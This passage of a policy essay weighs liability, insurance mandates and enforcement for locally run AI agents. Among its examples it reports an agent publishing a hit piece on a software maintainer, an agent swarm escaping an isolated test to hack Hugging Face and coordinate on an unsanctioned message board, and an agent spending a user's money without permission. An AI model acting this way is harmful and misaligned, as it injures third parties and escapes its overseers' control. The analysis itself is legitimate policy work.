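- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability cover.
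- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work.

A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusion forms. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved over 80% of these forms. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. *The coverage gap* reports that W.R. Berkley's would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it. AIG also filed an exclusion but said it had "no plans to implement" it, so the number of filings overstates how much cover insurers have already withdrawn.

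These exclusions do not distinguish between supervised and unsupervised agents. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-based learning system that can create content or responses, which includes the model behind a local agent. The exclusion then applies to harm "arising out of" that AI. Lyons expects disputes over the scope of that phrase, and an operator might argue that the harm arose from a person's decision to approve the action. If courts read the phrase broadly, the operator would lose its cover whether or not a person had approved the action, and if it could not pay, its victims would have no insurer to compensate them.

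### What the new AI policies require

Some insurers now explicitly cover AI, either through an addition to an existing policy or through a separate policy. Trout and colleagues found coverage limits of up to $50 million for losses such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement, but describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow in scope. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) lists Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb among the sellers, and also describes the market as fragmented and out of reach for many organisations.

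Human oversight can affect whether a business gets this cover and what it pays. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and when it hands decisions to a person. Ideally, the insurer would also see how often people override the agent, which is much more useful than a yes-or-no answer about oversight. Trout and colleagues also recommend testing repeatedly and making payouts depend on the customer continuing to meet a standard.

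One such standard, AIUC-1, requires technical tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues disclose that Trout's employer publishes the standard, and the employer would benefit if insurers made certification a condition of cover. Frequent testing is still a sound idea, because an annual questionnaire would soon be out of date for a system whose owner can change its model in an afternoon.

Trout and colleagues want model companies and cloud providers to share data with insurers so that monitoring is cheap enough for small businesses. A provider could report which tools an agent uses, how often it moves money, and whether it requests human approval when it should. A fully local agent has no provider to supply this data. Its insurer would have to rely on records from the operator's machine or pay for an inspection, so the agents with the fewest outside checks would also be the most expensive to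 insure.

### Whether operators could comply with a mandate now

Many established businesses might find it fairly easy to obey a law that accepted any liability policy without an AI exclusion, since policies that don't mention AI are still common. Some victims would get paid. But the price of that cover doesn't depend on whether anyone supervises the agent, so the law would do little to keep a reviewer in place, and insurers who realised what they were covering would probably add exclusions faster. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, damaged property and offences such as defamation, so it would not normally pay a stranger who lost $30,000 to a misdirected payment. The firm would need professional, cyber or dedicated AI cover for that.

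If the law required explicit AI cover, a large company with a narrow, well-documented agent could probably buy it. The $50 million limits far exceed what the payments firm would need, although its losses would have to fall within the policy's terms. Small firms would have much more trouble, and someone who runs a general-purpose agent at home might find no insurer. The current market therefore could not support a mandate for everyone who runs a local agent. It might support one for businesses whose agents do defined work with other people's money or records, if the government gave insurers time to develop the cover.

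Afroze proposes compulsory, member-owned mutual pools to provide the missing cover. The model is the shipowners' clubs that began in 1855, after British law placed new liabilities on shipowners that traditional insurers did not want to cover. The clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. AI developers and the organisations that use their systems would pay into a pool for their industry, and members with good safety practices, including human oversight, would pay less. Victims could claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could recover the money from a member who had ignored its oversight rules.

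This is closer to the deterrence proposal than any insurance now sold, because it combines guaranteed payment with premiums that depend on supervision. It would still miss most local agents, because Afroze suggests thresholds such as 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year, which would exclude hobbyists and most small firms. Shipowners' clubs can inspect a ship and check its crew's training. A pool for agents would have to measure oversight as well as any other insurer would, or it would end up giving discounts for token sign-offs.

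Other reformers want more insurance for the opposite reason, to speed up the adoption of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sets out four policy interventions to build a strong American market for AI insurance, so that insurance is "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Affordable cover would reassure many of them, and some would then use agents they now hold back.

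If a government imposed a universal mandate before such a market existed, operators who could not find a policy would have to stop using their agents or break the law. This would apply whether they approved every action or none, so they would have no reason to hire a reviewer. Some supporters of the proposal might still welcome the mandate as a way to slow automation.

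## Enforcing liability and insurance on private hardware

Even if everyone could buy suitable insurance, a mandate would work only if someone could detect operators who ignored it. Similarly, liability requires that a victim be able to identify a defendant. Both are easier with cars than with local agents. A car has a number plate and usually remains at the scene of a crash, whereas an agent runs on a private computer and the harm appears elsewhere, perhaps in a stranger's bank account.

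### What a victim has to prove

A victim may have to prove that an agent rather than a person took the harmful action, that the agent was working for a particular operator, and that nobody approved the action first. Every liability rule requires the victim to identify the operator. The other two facts matter when the law is stricter on agents than on people, or stricter on unsupervised agents than on supervised ones.

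Stricter rules for agents give operators a reason to deny having used one. Suppose a firm is strictly liable for an agent's wrong payment but liable only for carelessness when a clerk makes the same mistake. A firm that sent $30,000 to the wrong account could say that a clerk had mistyped the number, and the victim would then have to prove that the clerk was careless. The records that could disprove the firm's claim are on its own computers.

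In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that no one had claimed responsibility for it. Shambaugh had to investigate from the outside. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

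Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is persuasive about the run as a whole, because nobody stays awake for 59 hours to approve an agent's actions. It is weaker evidence about the post itself, which the operator could have approved during a brief check.

Shambaugh reported that the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. An anonymous admission doesn't give a court anyone to hold liable. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to identify the person behind an account. But the order may produce only a disposable email address, and the legal fees can easily exceed a modest loss.

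Even a technically skilled victim may depend on the operator to admit responsibility. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that a swarm of autonomous agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. The evaluation group METR later established that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to establish this, whereas someone running agents at home could have said nothing and deleted their records.

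### Records in three kinds of set-up

The available evidence depends on where the agent and its model run.

| Set-up | Records held by outsiders | Records only the operator holds | Evidence of human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider hosts both agent and model | Prompts, outputs, actions and account details | Very little | Often direct, if the provider's software asks for approval |
| Local agent, hosted model | Prompts, the model's tool requests and account details | Approval settings and the full record of what ran | Indirect, from timing |
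| Everything local | Only what the bank, website or email service recorded | Everything else | Indirect, from the pattern of activity |

In the middle row, the provider can sometimes tell from its log that nobody approved an action. OpenClaw returns the result of each tool request to the model in a later prompt. If a payment's result comes back half a second after the request, no one can have read the request before the payment was made. A two-minute gap is ambiguous, because a person or a slow website could have caused it.

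The victim has to obtain those logs before the provider deletes them. Providers usually keep logs for a limited time, and some business customers can arrange for them to keep none. Courts can order a provider to preserve logs, as a federal court did with OpenAI's ChatGPT logs in 2025 during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. But a victim who doesn't know who the operator is probably doesn't know which provider to ask.

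When an agent runs entirely on local hardware, the best evidence is on the operator's disk. Jin and colleagues note that OpenClaw stores its memory there as plain text files and that its main folder may also contain transcripts and session data. An investigator who obtained an untouched copy could learn a lot, but the operator can delete or edit those files.

Jin and colleagues want agents to keep a more structured record, linking each instruction to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it called, the permission checks it passed and the effects of its actions. The permission checks would show whether OpenClaw had stopped to ask a person. But they also advise operators to keep transcripts only as long as debugging or review requires, since months of logs can reveal a person's health, habits and relationships. This is sensible for privacy, but the operator may have deleted the transcripts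 by the time a victim discovers the harm.

An operator can make a log harder to falsify by regularly sending its insurer a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log's contents. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it would change if any entry changed, so the insurer could detect an approval that the operator had added after a claim. The insurer could not tell whether a person gave the original approval, because a script can also press "approve".

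### Presuming that nobody approved the action

A legislature could require courts to presume that an action was unsupervised unless the operator produced records showing that a person had approved it. American courts can already penalise a party for destroying evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit, but they usually accept routine deletion before then. Under the presumption, missing records would count against the operator whatever the reason.

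This matters most under the split rule, which makes operators strictly liable only for actions that nobody approved. Suppose victims can identify the payments firm after a share *i* of its errors, and can prove in a share *e* of those cases that nobody approved the payment. If they can't prove negligence in the remaining cases, a firm that reviews nothing expects to pay *i* × *e* × $60,000 a month in damages. A firm that reviews properly pays no damages but spends $20,000 a month on review. Review is cheaper only when *i* × *e* exceeds one-third.

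If victims can prove the lack of approval half the time, they must be able to identify the firm after more than two-thirds of its errors. The presumption raises *e* to 1 for a firm with no approval records, which lowers the required identification rate to one-third. The payments firm's identification rate, *i*, would probably exceed either threshold, because its bank knows whose account the money left. For an agent that posts under an invented name, *i* may be close to zero, and the presumption achieves nothing because no identified firm can be required to produce records.

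The presumption also makes hiding more valuable. At a proof rate of one-half, a firm that victims can always identify expects to pay $30,000 a month for its unreviewed agent. The presumption doubles that to $60,000, and so doubles what the firm would save by making itself untraceable. A payments firm can't readily do this, but a hobbyist whose agent only writes posts or sends messages often can.

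### Where someone could check for insurance

Police can look up a car's number plate to find out whether the car is insured, but no one can do the same for a program on a private computer. OpenClaw could require a valid policy number to start, but its code is open, so any competent programmer could remove the check. An official would have to check for insurance when the agent needs something from an institution that knows who its customer is.

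Banks are well placed to check for insurance because the law already requires them to verify their customers' identities. A bank could ask for proof of insurance before it let a customer's software start payments. That would catch the payments firm if its agent connected through the bank's official interface for software. But if the agent used a browser in which its owner was already logged in, the bank might mistake it for an ordinary customer.

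A bank may find it easier to check that a person has approved a payment than to check that an agent is insured. EU rules generally require customers to confirm electronic payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, with exceptions for small payments and some corporate systems. An agent that can read its owner's messages could enter the code itself. A fingerprint on the owner's phone is harder for an agent to supply, so a bank that required one for large transfers would enforce a form of human sign-off without relying on insurance.

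Online platforms are another possible checkpoint, and one US proposal would give them a way to identify agents. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft that the Virginia senator released in June, would require large platforms to let users act through agents of their choice. Providers of these agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The draft expressly counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so it would cover an OpenClaw user at home. Platforms could refuse access to unregistered agents.

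Registration would work somewhat like a number plate. The draft also directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for how an agent proves its identity, its registration and the limits of its authority. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) lists revocable credentials and auditable records among these standards. Such a credential could include an insurance policy number, and the insurer could revoke the credential when the cover lapsed.

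The draft does not make insurance a condition of registration, though. Applicants could register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings because of the financial risks, and might try to use that power to require insurance. A platform that demanded insurance on its own initiative would be in a weaker position, since the draft is mainly meant to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Any usage conditions it set would have to be reasonably proportional to its costs and risks.

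The draft would also do little for a stranger whom an agent harms. It would require the agent to avoid foreseeable harm to its user, but not to other people. The agent would have to keep real-time records, but only for the user, who could order it to delete them. Someone who runs an agent for themselves could therefore lawfully erase the evidence that a victim needs.

Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July, and it is now before the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. OpenClaw's browser tools make this possible, so an uninsured agent could bypass the registry. The bill covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers, which would exclude the gym booking system that Andrew's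 agent exploited. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the privacy and security arrangements the draft depends on are not yet in place.

Business registries could ask companies every year about their agents and insurance. This would resemble the Texas bond requirement for oil producers, but it would be harder to verify. Texas could count wells, while a registry would mostly have to rely on a company's statement that it had no agents. A company that made a false declaration could still face a penalty if an accident revealed it.

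Professional licensing is more promising because some professionals, such as solicitors in England and Wales, already need liability insurance to practise. Their regulator could require the policy to cover mistakes by AI agents, and could withdraw the licence of anyone who let the cover lapse. Business clients can also ask for a certificate of insurance before they give a contractor access to their files. The accountant in the earlier example might face both checks, but neither would apply to someone who runs an agent as a hobby.

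### How many people comply

Car insurance shows what a mandate can achieve under favourable conditions. According to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025), 15.4% of American drivers had no insurance in 2023, although 49 states and the District of Columbia require it. The rate ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Nationally, 33.4% of drivers had either no insurance or too little to pay for the harm they caused, ten percentage points more than in 2017. The council, which insurers support, presumes that the uninsured rate has kept rising in most states because insurance has become less affordable.

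An auto insurance mandate that reaches about 85% of drivers still helps many victims. But states register cars, license drivers and police the roads, and drivers cannot hide as easily as people who run AI agents on their own hardware. A mandate for local agents would lack most of these advantages.

San José's gun-insurance ordinance is a closer comparison because it covers something people keep at home. Since January 2023, the California city has required gun owners to hold a homeowner's, renter's or gun liability policy that covers accidental use (City of San José, 2023). NBC Bay Area's *San Jose Establishes Fines for New Gun Law* lists fines of $250 for a first offence, $500 for a second and $1,000 for a third within a year.

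San José has barely any way to find gun owners who break its insurance requirement. Owners fill in a form and keep it with the weapon, but don't have to send it to anyone. San José Inside's *San José Reports No Citations under New Gun Law* (2023) reported that the city relied on an "honor system", had no data on compliance and had not cited any of its estimated 52,000 gun owners by the end of February 2023. In July, after a federal judge had upheld the requirement, police were preparing for a second round of training and still hadn't issued a citation, according to San José Spotlight. In *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. City of San Jose*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in September 2024, both sides agreed that the ordinance had no history of enforcement.

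Some owners must already have complied through their home insurance, and others may have bought cover because the law required it. But the ordinance gave those who already had cover no new reason to store their guns safely. Jennifer Mascia, a journalist quoted in San José Inside, said insurers had told her they would not recalculate their rates. Owners did not have to give insurers their guns' serial numbers.

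Fines on this scale would deter few agent operators. If a policy costs $200 a year and the fine is $250, buying the policy saves money only if the annual chance of being caught exceeds 80%. The payments firm has much more to gain by evading the law. If it has only $10,000 to lose per claim, running the agent with no insurance and no reviewer costs it $20,000 a month, compared with $35,000 for full insurance and review. The expected penalty would have to exceed $15,000 a month to change the firm's choice.

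Accurate premiums make this problem worse because they are highest for operators who don't review their agents' work. Those operators gain the most from going uninsured, while careful operators are more likely to comply. Insurers would then have good claims data on supervised agents but little on unsupervised ones.

A mandate would probably work reasonably well for licensed professionals and for firms whose banks or clients ask for proof of insurance. For hobbyists, it would probably work about as well as the San José ordinance. Victims could protect themselves in part by buying their own cover, as American drivers do against uninsured motorists. Uninsured-motorist cover also pays after a hit-and-run, so a similar policy could compensate someone harmed by an untraceable agent. But victims would pay the premiums, and operators would have no more reason to supervise their agents.

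### Making the model's developer pay

A victim who can't find the operator may still be able to find the company that trained the model. Developers usually publish open-weight models under their own names, and the largest could pay claims that would bankrupt most operators.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would make these developers strictly liable for the worst accidents. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort, in a training run and that control a model capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

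- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Under the bill, a company that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives for five years after release. The company could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which accompanied the bill in July, argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when the company holds the evidence about a model's design and training.

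This would give some victims a defendant who can pay, although an extreme catastrophe could exceed even a large developer's assets. It would not help the victims of ordinary mistakes. The payments firm's unreviewed agent causes $720,000 of harm a year, so it would take almost 1,400 such firms to cause $1 billion of harm in a year. A court also might not count misdirected money as property damage.

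The bill also would not give operators a reason to keep human sign-off. It exempts deployers and end users from liability under its own terms, though they would remain liable under other laws and could still face negligence claims. But victims who can collect from a large developer have less reason to pursue an operator with few assets, which would slightly weaken whatever incentive the operator had.

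The developer could not easily restore that incentive. It might want to require in its licence that anyone who runs the model without sign-off reimburse it for damages, but the bill voids contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. Although this protects small firms from having to accept a large company's risks, it also prevents the developer from charging careless operators for the risk they add. The developer could train the model to ask for confirmation before drastic actions, but operators can retrain an open-weight model or use other software to confirm automatically.

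### The exemption for open-source software

European law protects some developers whom the American model bill might reach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to the preamble. Publishing the software in an open repository is not in itself a commercial activity. Supplying it becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

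It is less clear how the exclusion applies to open-weight models. Some licences restrict who may use a model or for what purpose, so the model may not count as free and open-source software. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially. A volunteer who publishes a modified model for free has a much stronger claim to the exclusion.

A company that builds excluded software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. Victims can therefore sue a business that sells a finished agent containing such software. But if an operator downloads a free model and a free agent program and combines them at home, and both are non-commercial, a victim has no manufacturer to sue under the directive and must rely on the operator's liability under national law.

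### Would liability end open release?

Many defenders of open models fear that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to pay for harm others caused with them. A developer that gives its weights away cannot add the cost of claims to its prices, as a company that hosts its model can. If a million people downloaded a model and each caused an average of $50 of harm a year, full liability would cost its developer $250 million over five years.

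The model bill avoids most of that cost by covering only catastrophes. A developer that estimated a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm over five years would face an expected cost of $1 million, which a company the size of Meta could easily afford. At a one-in-ten chance, the expected cost would be $100 million and the company might well keep the model private, which supporters of strict liability could reasonably say is the right decision.

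That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the public gets most of the benefit of an open model. Researchers and small businesses use it without paying, so the developer would bear the full cost of an accident but receive only a fraction of the gains. Suppose a release would bring its developer $20 million and everyone else $200 million, while the expected cost of catastrophes is $100 million. The release would be worthwhile for society, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose $80 million.

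In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) suggested ways to limit this effect. Congress could consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of open weights, but let them apply for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions. Or it could restrict liability to the largest developers and exclude smaller, decentralised open-source projects. Arnold also suggested that the government subsidise secure platforms for open-source development.

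Arnold also warned against making developers pay only when someone steals a model's weights. Such a rule could lead a company to publish the weights itself, because nobody can steal what is already public. Liability for open release would remove that incentive.

The claim that liability would end open release seems exaggerated. The model bill exempts universities and developers below its computing threshold, so many smaller models could still be released. The largest open-weight models are at more risk, especially if insurers refuse to cover a loss that could arise from any of a million unknown computers. A safe harbour could reassure their developers, but if it required only testing before release, it would not affect whether operators later approved their agents' actions.

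Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. The model bill would apply whenever someone used the developer's AI model in the state or a resident suffered catastrophic harm, but the US Constitution allows a state's courts to hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. A developer that only posted weights on a public website could argue that it had no such connection. Even if the victim won, collecting the money would be difficult unless the developer had assets in the United States or a court in its home country agreed to enforce the judgment.

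If American developers stopped publishing their best models while Chinese developers continued, many operators would switch to Chinese models. A victim would then face an operator with little money and a developer beyond the court's reach. The law could instead hold local distributors of foreign models liable, much as EU product law does with importers. The model bill, however, exempts distributors and hosting platforms from the liability it creates, along with deployers and end users.

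## Harms too small or too widely spread to bring to court

Some of the harm agents cause would go uncompensated even if every operator were insured and easy to find, because no victim would have reason or means to sue. Since such diffuse harm produces no claims, it adds nothing to premiums and so weakens insurance as well as liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance stops tracking risk accurately where liability is underenforced.

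### Why real harm produces no claim

The loss is often smaller than the cost of suing. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. An agent that sends invoices could overcharge thousands of customers by similar amounts. Mass messages, such as the texts from Chris Boyd's agent, harm each recipient even less.

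Many agents can also together cause a harm that no single operator caused. Suppose 5,000 people tell their agents to buy a popular graphics card when its price dips. The agents all buy in the same minute, which raises the price by $10 for 100,000 other customers and costs them $1 million in total. Removing any one agent would have changed the price by a fraction of a cent, so identifying all 5,000 operators would not show that any one of them caused the loss.

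Those customers' loss is also purely financial. Negligence law often excludes such "pure economic loss", partly because one mistake could otherwise make someone liable to an unlimited number of people. It is also hard to recover damages for lost opportunities. If an employer's AI agent wrongly discards the application of someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, the applicant cannot show they would probably have got it, and many courts would award nothing. This caution is partly justified because the card's seller and the successful applicant gain part of what the victims lose, so the loss to society is smaller than the victims' losses.

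Finally, the harm may fall on an institution or the public. Agents could flood a government consultation with comments from invented citizens, which would waste officials' time and mislead them about public opinion, but no citizen could point to a loss of their own. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 consultation on US internet rules were fake. Agents would make such a campaign cheaper and the comments more varied. (People can also lose influence over decisions without anyone suffering an injury, which is a separate problem.)

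### When one victim in twenty sues

Suppose a firm's agent sends 100,000 invoices a month and overcharges 2,000 customers by $30 each. The harm is $60,000 a month, as in the payments example, but it falls on 2,000 people instead of two. Checking every invoice, at 20 cents each, costs $20,000 a month. It catches three-quarters of the errors and so prevents $45,000 of harm.

The firm would keep its reviewers if every victim recovered the money. If only one in twenty sues, the firm's expected liability without review is $3,000 a month, a twentieth of the harm. Review would reduce that liability by $2,250, so the firm would not spend $20,000 on it. If the riskiest tenth of its invoices contained 60% of the avoidable errors, checking only those would save the firm $1,350, so it would not spend $2,000 on that either.

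Compulsory insurance would not change this. An insurer that could tell perfectly whether review took place would charge $3,000 without review and $750 with it, so the discount would also be $2,250.

### Multiplying damages

A court can make up for the lawsuits that victims never bring by awarding more in those they do. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should be the harm, *H*, divided by the chance of being held liable, *q*. The operator then expects to pay *q* × *H*/*q* = *H*.

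If *q* is one in twenty, a customer who lost $30 would receive $600, including $570 in punitive damages. If 100 of the 2,000 victims sue each month, the firm pays $60,000, and review again saves it $45,000.

The court has to know *q*, though, and the award can change it. Someone who would not sue for $30 may well sue for $600. If half the victims sued, the firm would pay $600,000 a month for $60,000 of harm. The court would therefore have to predict how many victims would sue for the larger award.

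Jurors may also struggle to calculate punitive damages. Viscusi, in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, gave 353 people eligible for jury service a formula to apply to several cases, and few reached the correct award. Respondents tended to abandon the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer or news coverage suggested a figure.

American law also makes the multiplier hard to apply. Polinsky and Shavell observe that it emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and a mistaken invoice is not very reprehensible. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, though it allowed for exceptions when the loss is small. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) considers how punitive damages might address harm to people who are not in court. *State Farm*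 seems to restrict awards for such harm, which the multiplier is meant to cover.

Even a correctly calculated multiplier does not restore the full incentive if the operator cannot pay the award. For a $30,000 misdirected payment with *q* at one in twenty, the correct award is $600,000. An operator with $10,000 pays $10,000 with or without the multiplier, so its expected liability stays at $500 per error. The multiplier restores the full incentive only if the operator's assets are at least *H*/*q*. Insurance could help, but many policies exclude punitive damages, and some American states forbid insuring against them. The multiplier works better for small losses, because many operators could pay a $600 award, provided that few victims claim at once.

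### Class and representative actions

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. It mainly solves the problem of small losses. The invoicing firm's overcharges total $720,000 a year, which could justify a lawsuit costing $200,000 even though no single $30 loss could. If the class includes every victim and wins, *q* rises to nearly one without a multiplier.

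Hartzog notes in *BIPA* that American plaintiffs have trouble getting courts to certify a class, and that online terms of use often require customers to arbitrate instead. Strangers harmed by an agent have not agreed to any terms, so arbitration should be less of a problem for them.

Courts certify a class action only if the victims have enough in common. Apple tried to stop one over facial recognition in its Photos app by arguing that the case depended on proof about each user's choices. An Illinois judge certified the class anyway in June 2026, and a federal appeals court rejected Apple's appeal the following month, according to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. The argument might work better for an operator whose agent does not follow a fixed script, since the agent may make a different mistake with each customer.

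In the European Union, member states must let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, bring representative actions for groups of consumers. These actions cover breaches of listed EU laws by traders, so they could not be used against a hobbyist. Combining claims also does not make a loss compensable, so if the law awards nothing for a lost opportunity, a group of 10,000 people who each lost one would receive nothing.

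### Fixed damages in Illinois

A legislature can instead set a sum that victims may claim without proving loss. Illinois did this in its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which requires private entities to give notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it is greater.

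Fixed damages help with small losses and with losses that courts seldom recognise. Hartzog argues that American privacy law is not built for "diffuse and incremental harm", because courts look for an obvious physical or financial injury. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a mother could sue over a Six Flags amusement park's collection of her son's fingerprint without consent, without having to show that he had suffered any other harm.

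Plaintiffs filed no lawsuits under the law for years, but they have filed several thousand since 2018 (Ferrero 2025, *Identifiable to Whom?*). The law has also changed what companies do. Hartzog reports that in May 2020 Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs for its facial recognition app, cancelled all its Illinois contracts except those with law enforcement, hoping to avoid an injunction and large damages. Meta switched off some filters in Illinois and Texas to prevent what it called "meritless and distracting litigation" (quoted in Mondaq's *A Social Media Influencer's Nightmare*).

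The damages can also be far out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that a new claim arose each time an employee of the White Castle restaurant chain scanned a finger, and the company said this could cost it more than $17 billion. In the Seventh Circuit case *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), a truck driver says a railway scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed about $7.5 million without proving any loss.

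Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024 to allow each person only one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. In *Clay*, the federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect this to lower settlements, though Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* warns that the state's own courts may disagree. Large companies can still face very large claims under the limit. Young reports that as many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each from Apple, a total of $32.5 billion.

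These figures arise because fixed damages and class actions each correct for victims who don't sue, so using both corrects twice. An award of $1,000 for a $30 loss gives the right incentive if about one victim in 33 claims it, but a class action can include every victim. At $1,000 for each overcharge, the invoicing firm would owe $24 million a year for $720,000 of harm. A legislature could avoid this by setting a lower sum for class actions. Judges may also be able to reduce awards, since the Supreme Court of Illinois suggested that damages under BIPA are discretionary and need not destroy a business.

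Excessive damages can make firms abandon an activity instead of doing it more carefully. Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience* describes companies disabling features in states with biometric laws. An operator facing ruinous fixed damages might likewise give up an agent that would be worth running under a reviewer's supervision.

BIPA's success also depends on victims knowing whom to sue. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a study for a technology industry group, found that 88% of the lawsuits were disputes between employees and employers over biometric timekeeping. Employees know who scanned their fingers, but someone harmed by a local agent may not know who runs it.

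Suing the technology company instead may not work if the data stays on a user's device. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that a case against Samsung failed because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data. By the same reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model would probably not be liable for face scans made by a fully local agent, but the operator could be, since BIPA covers individuals as well as companies.

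### Market-share liability

When victims cannot prove which of several defendants harmed them, a court can divide the damages among the defendants by market share. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose product her mother had taken.

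California already had a rule for such uncertainty. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, who could not prove whose shot had hit him, so each hunter had to prove that his own shot had not. Both hunters were in court, but Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, so the court in her case created a new rule. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the dose that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

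Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm that its sales caused. But as Justice Richardson objected in dissent, a company may have to pay in a particular case even though it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

The rule suits DES because every company sold the same drug, so a company's sales were a good measure of the harm it did. Agents differ in their models, permissions and supervision, so an operator's share of all agent activity is a poor measure of its share of the harm. In the graphics card example, the shares are easy to calculate, at $200 for each of the 5,000 agents. But the loss would still be purely economic, and none of the operators did anything wrong by buying a card.

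Market-share liability would be easier to apply to the few large model developers, but, like other liability placed on developers, it would give operators no reason to keep a reviewer.

### Public enforcement

A regulator or attorney general can act when no individual has a claim, which makes public enforcement the main remedy for harm to the public. After the fake comments on internet rules, for example, New York's attorney general obtained more than $4 million from three companies involved. Regulators can also fine a firm for overcharging 2,000 customers without waiting for those customers to complain. They would have more trouble with the graphics card buyers, because American rules on market manipulation generally require intent.

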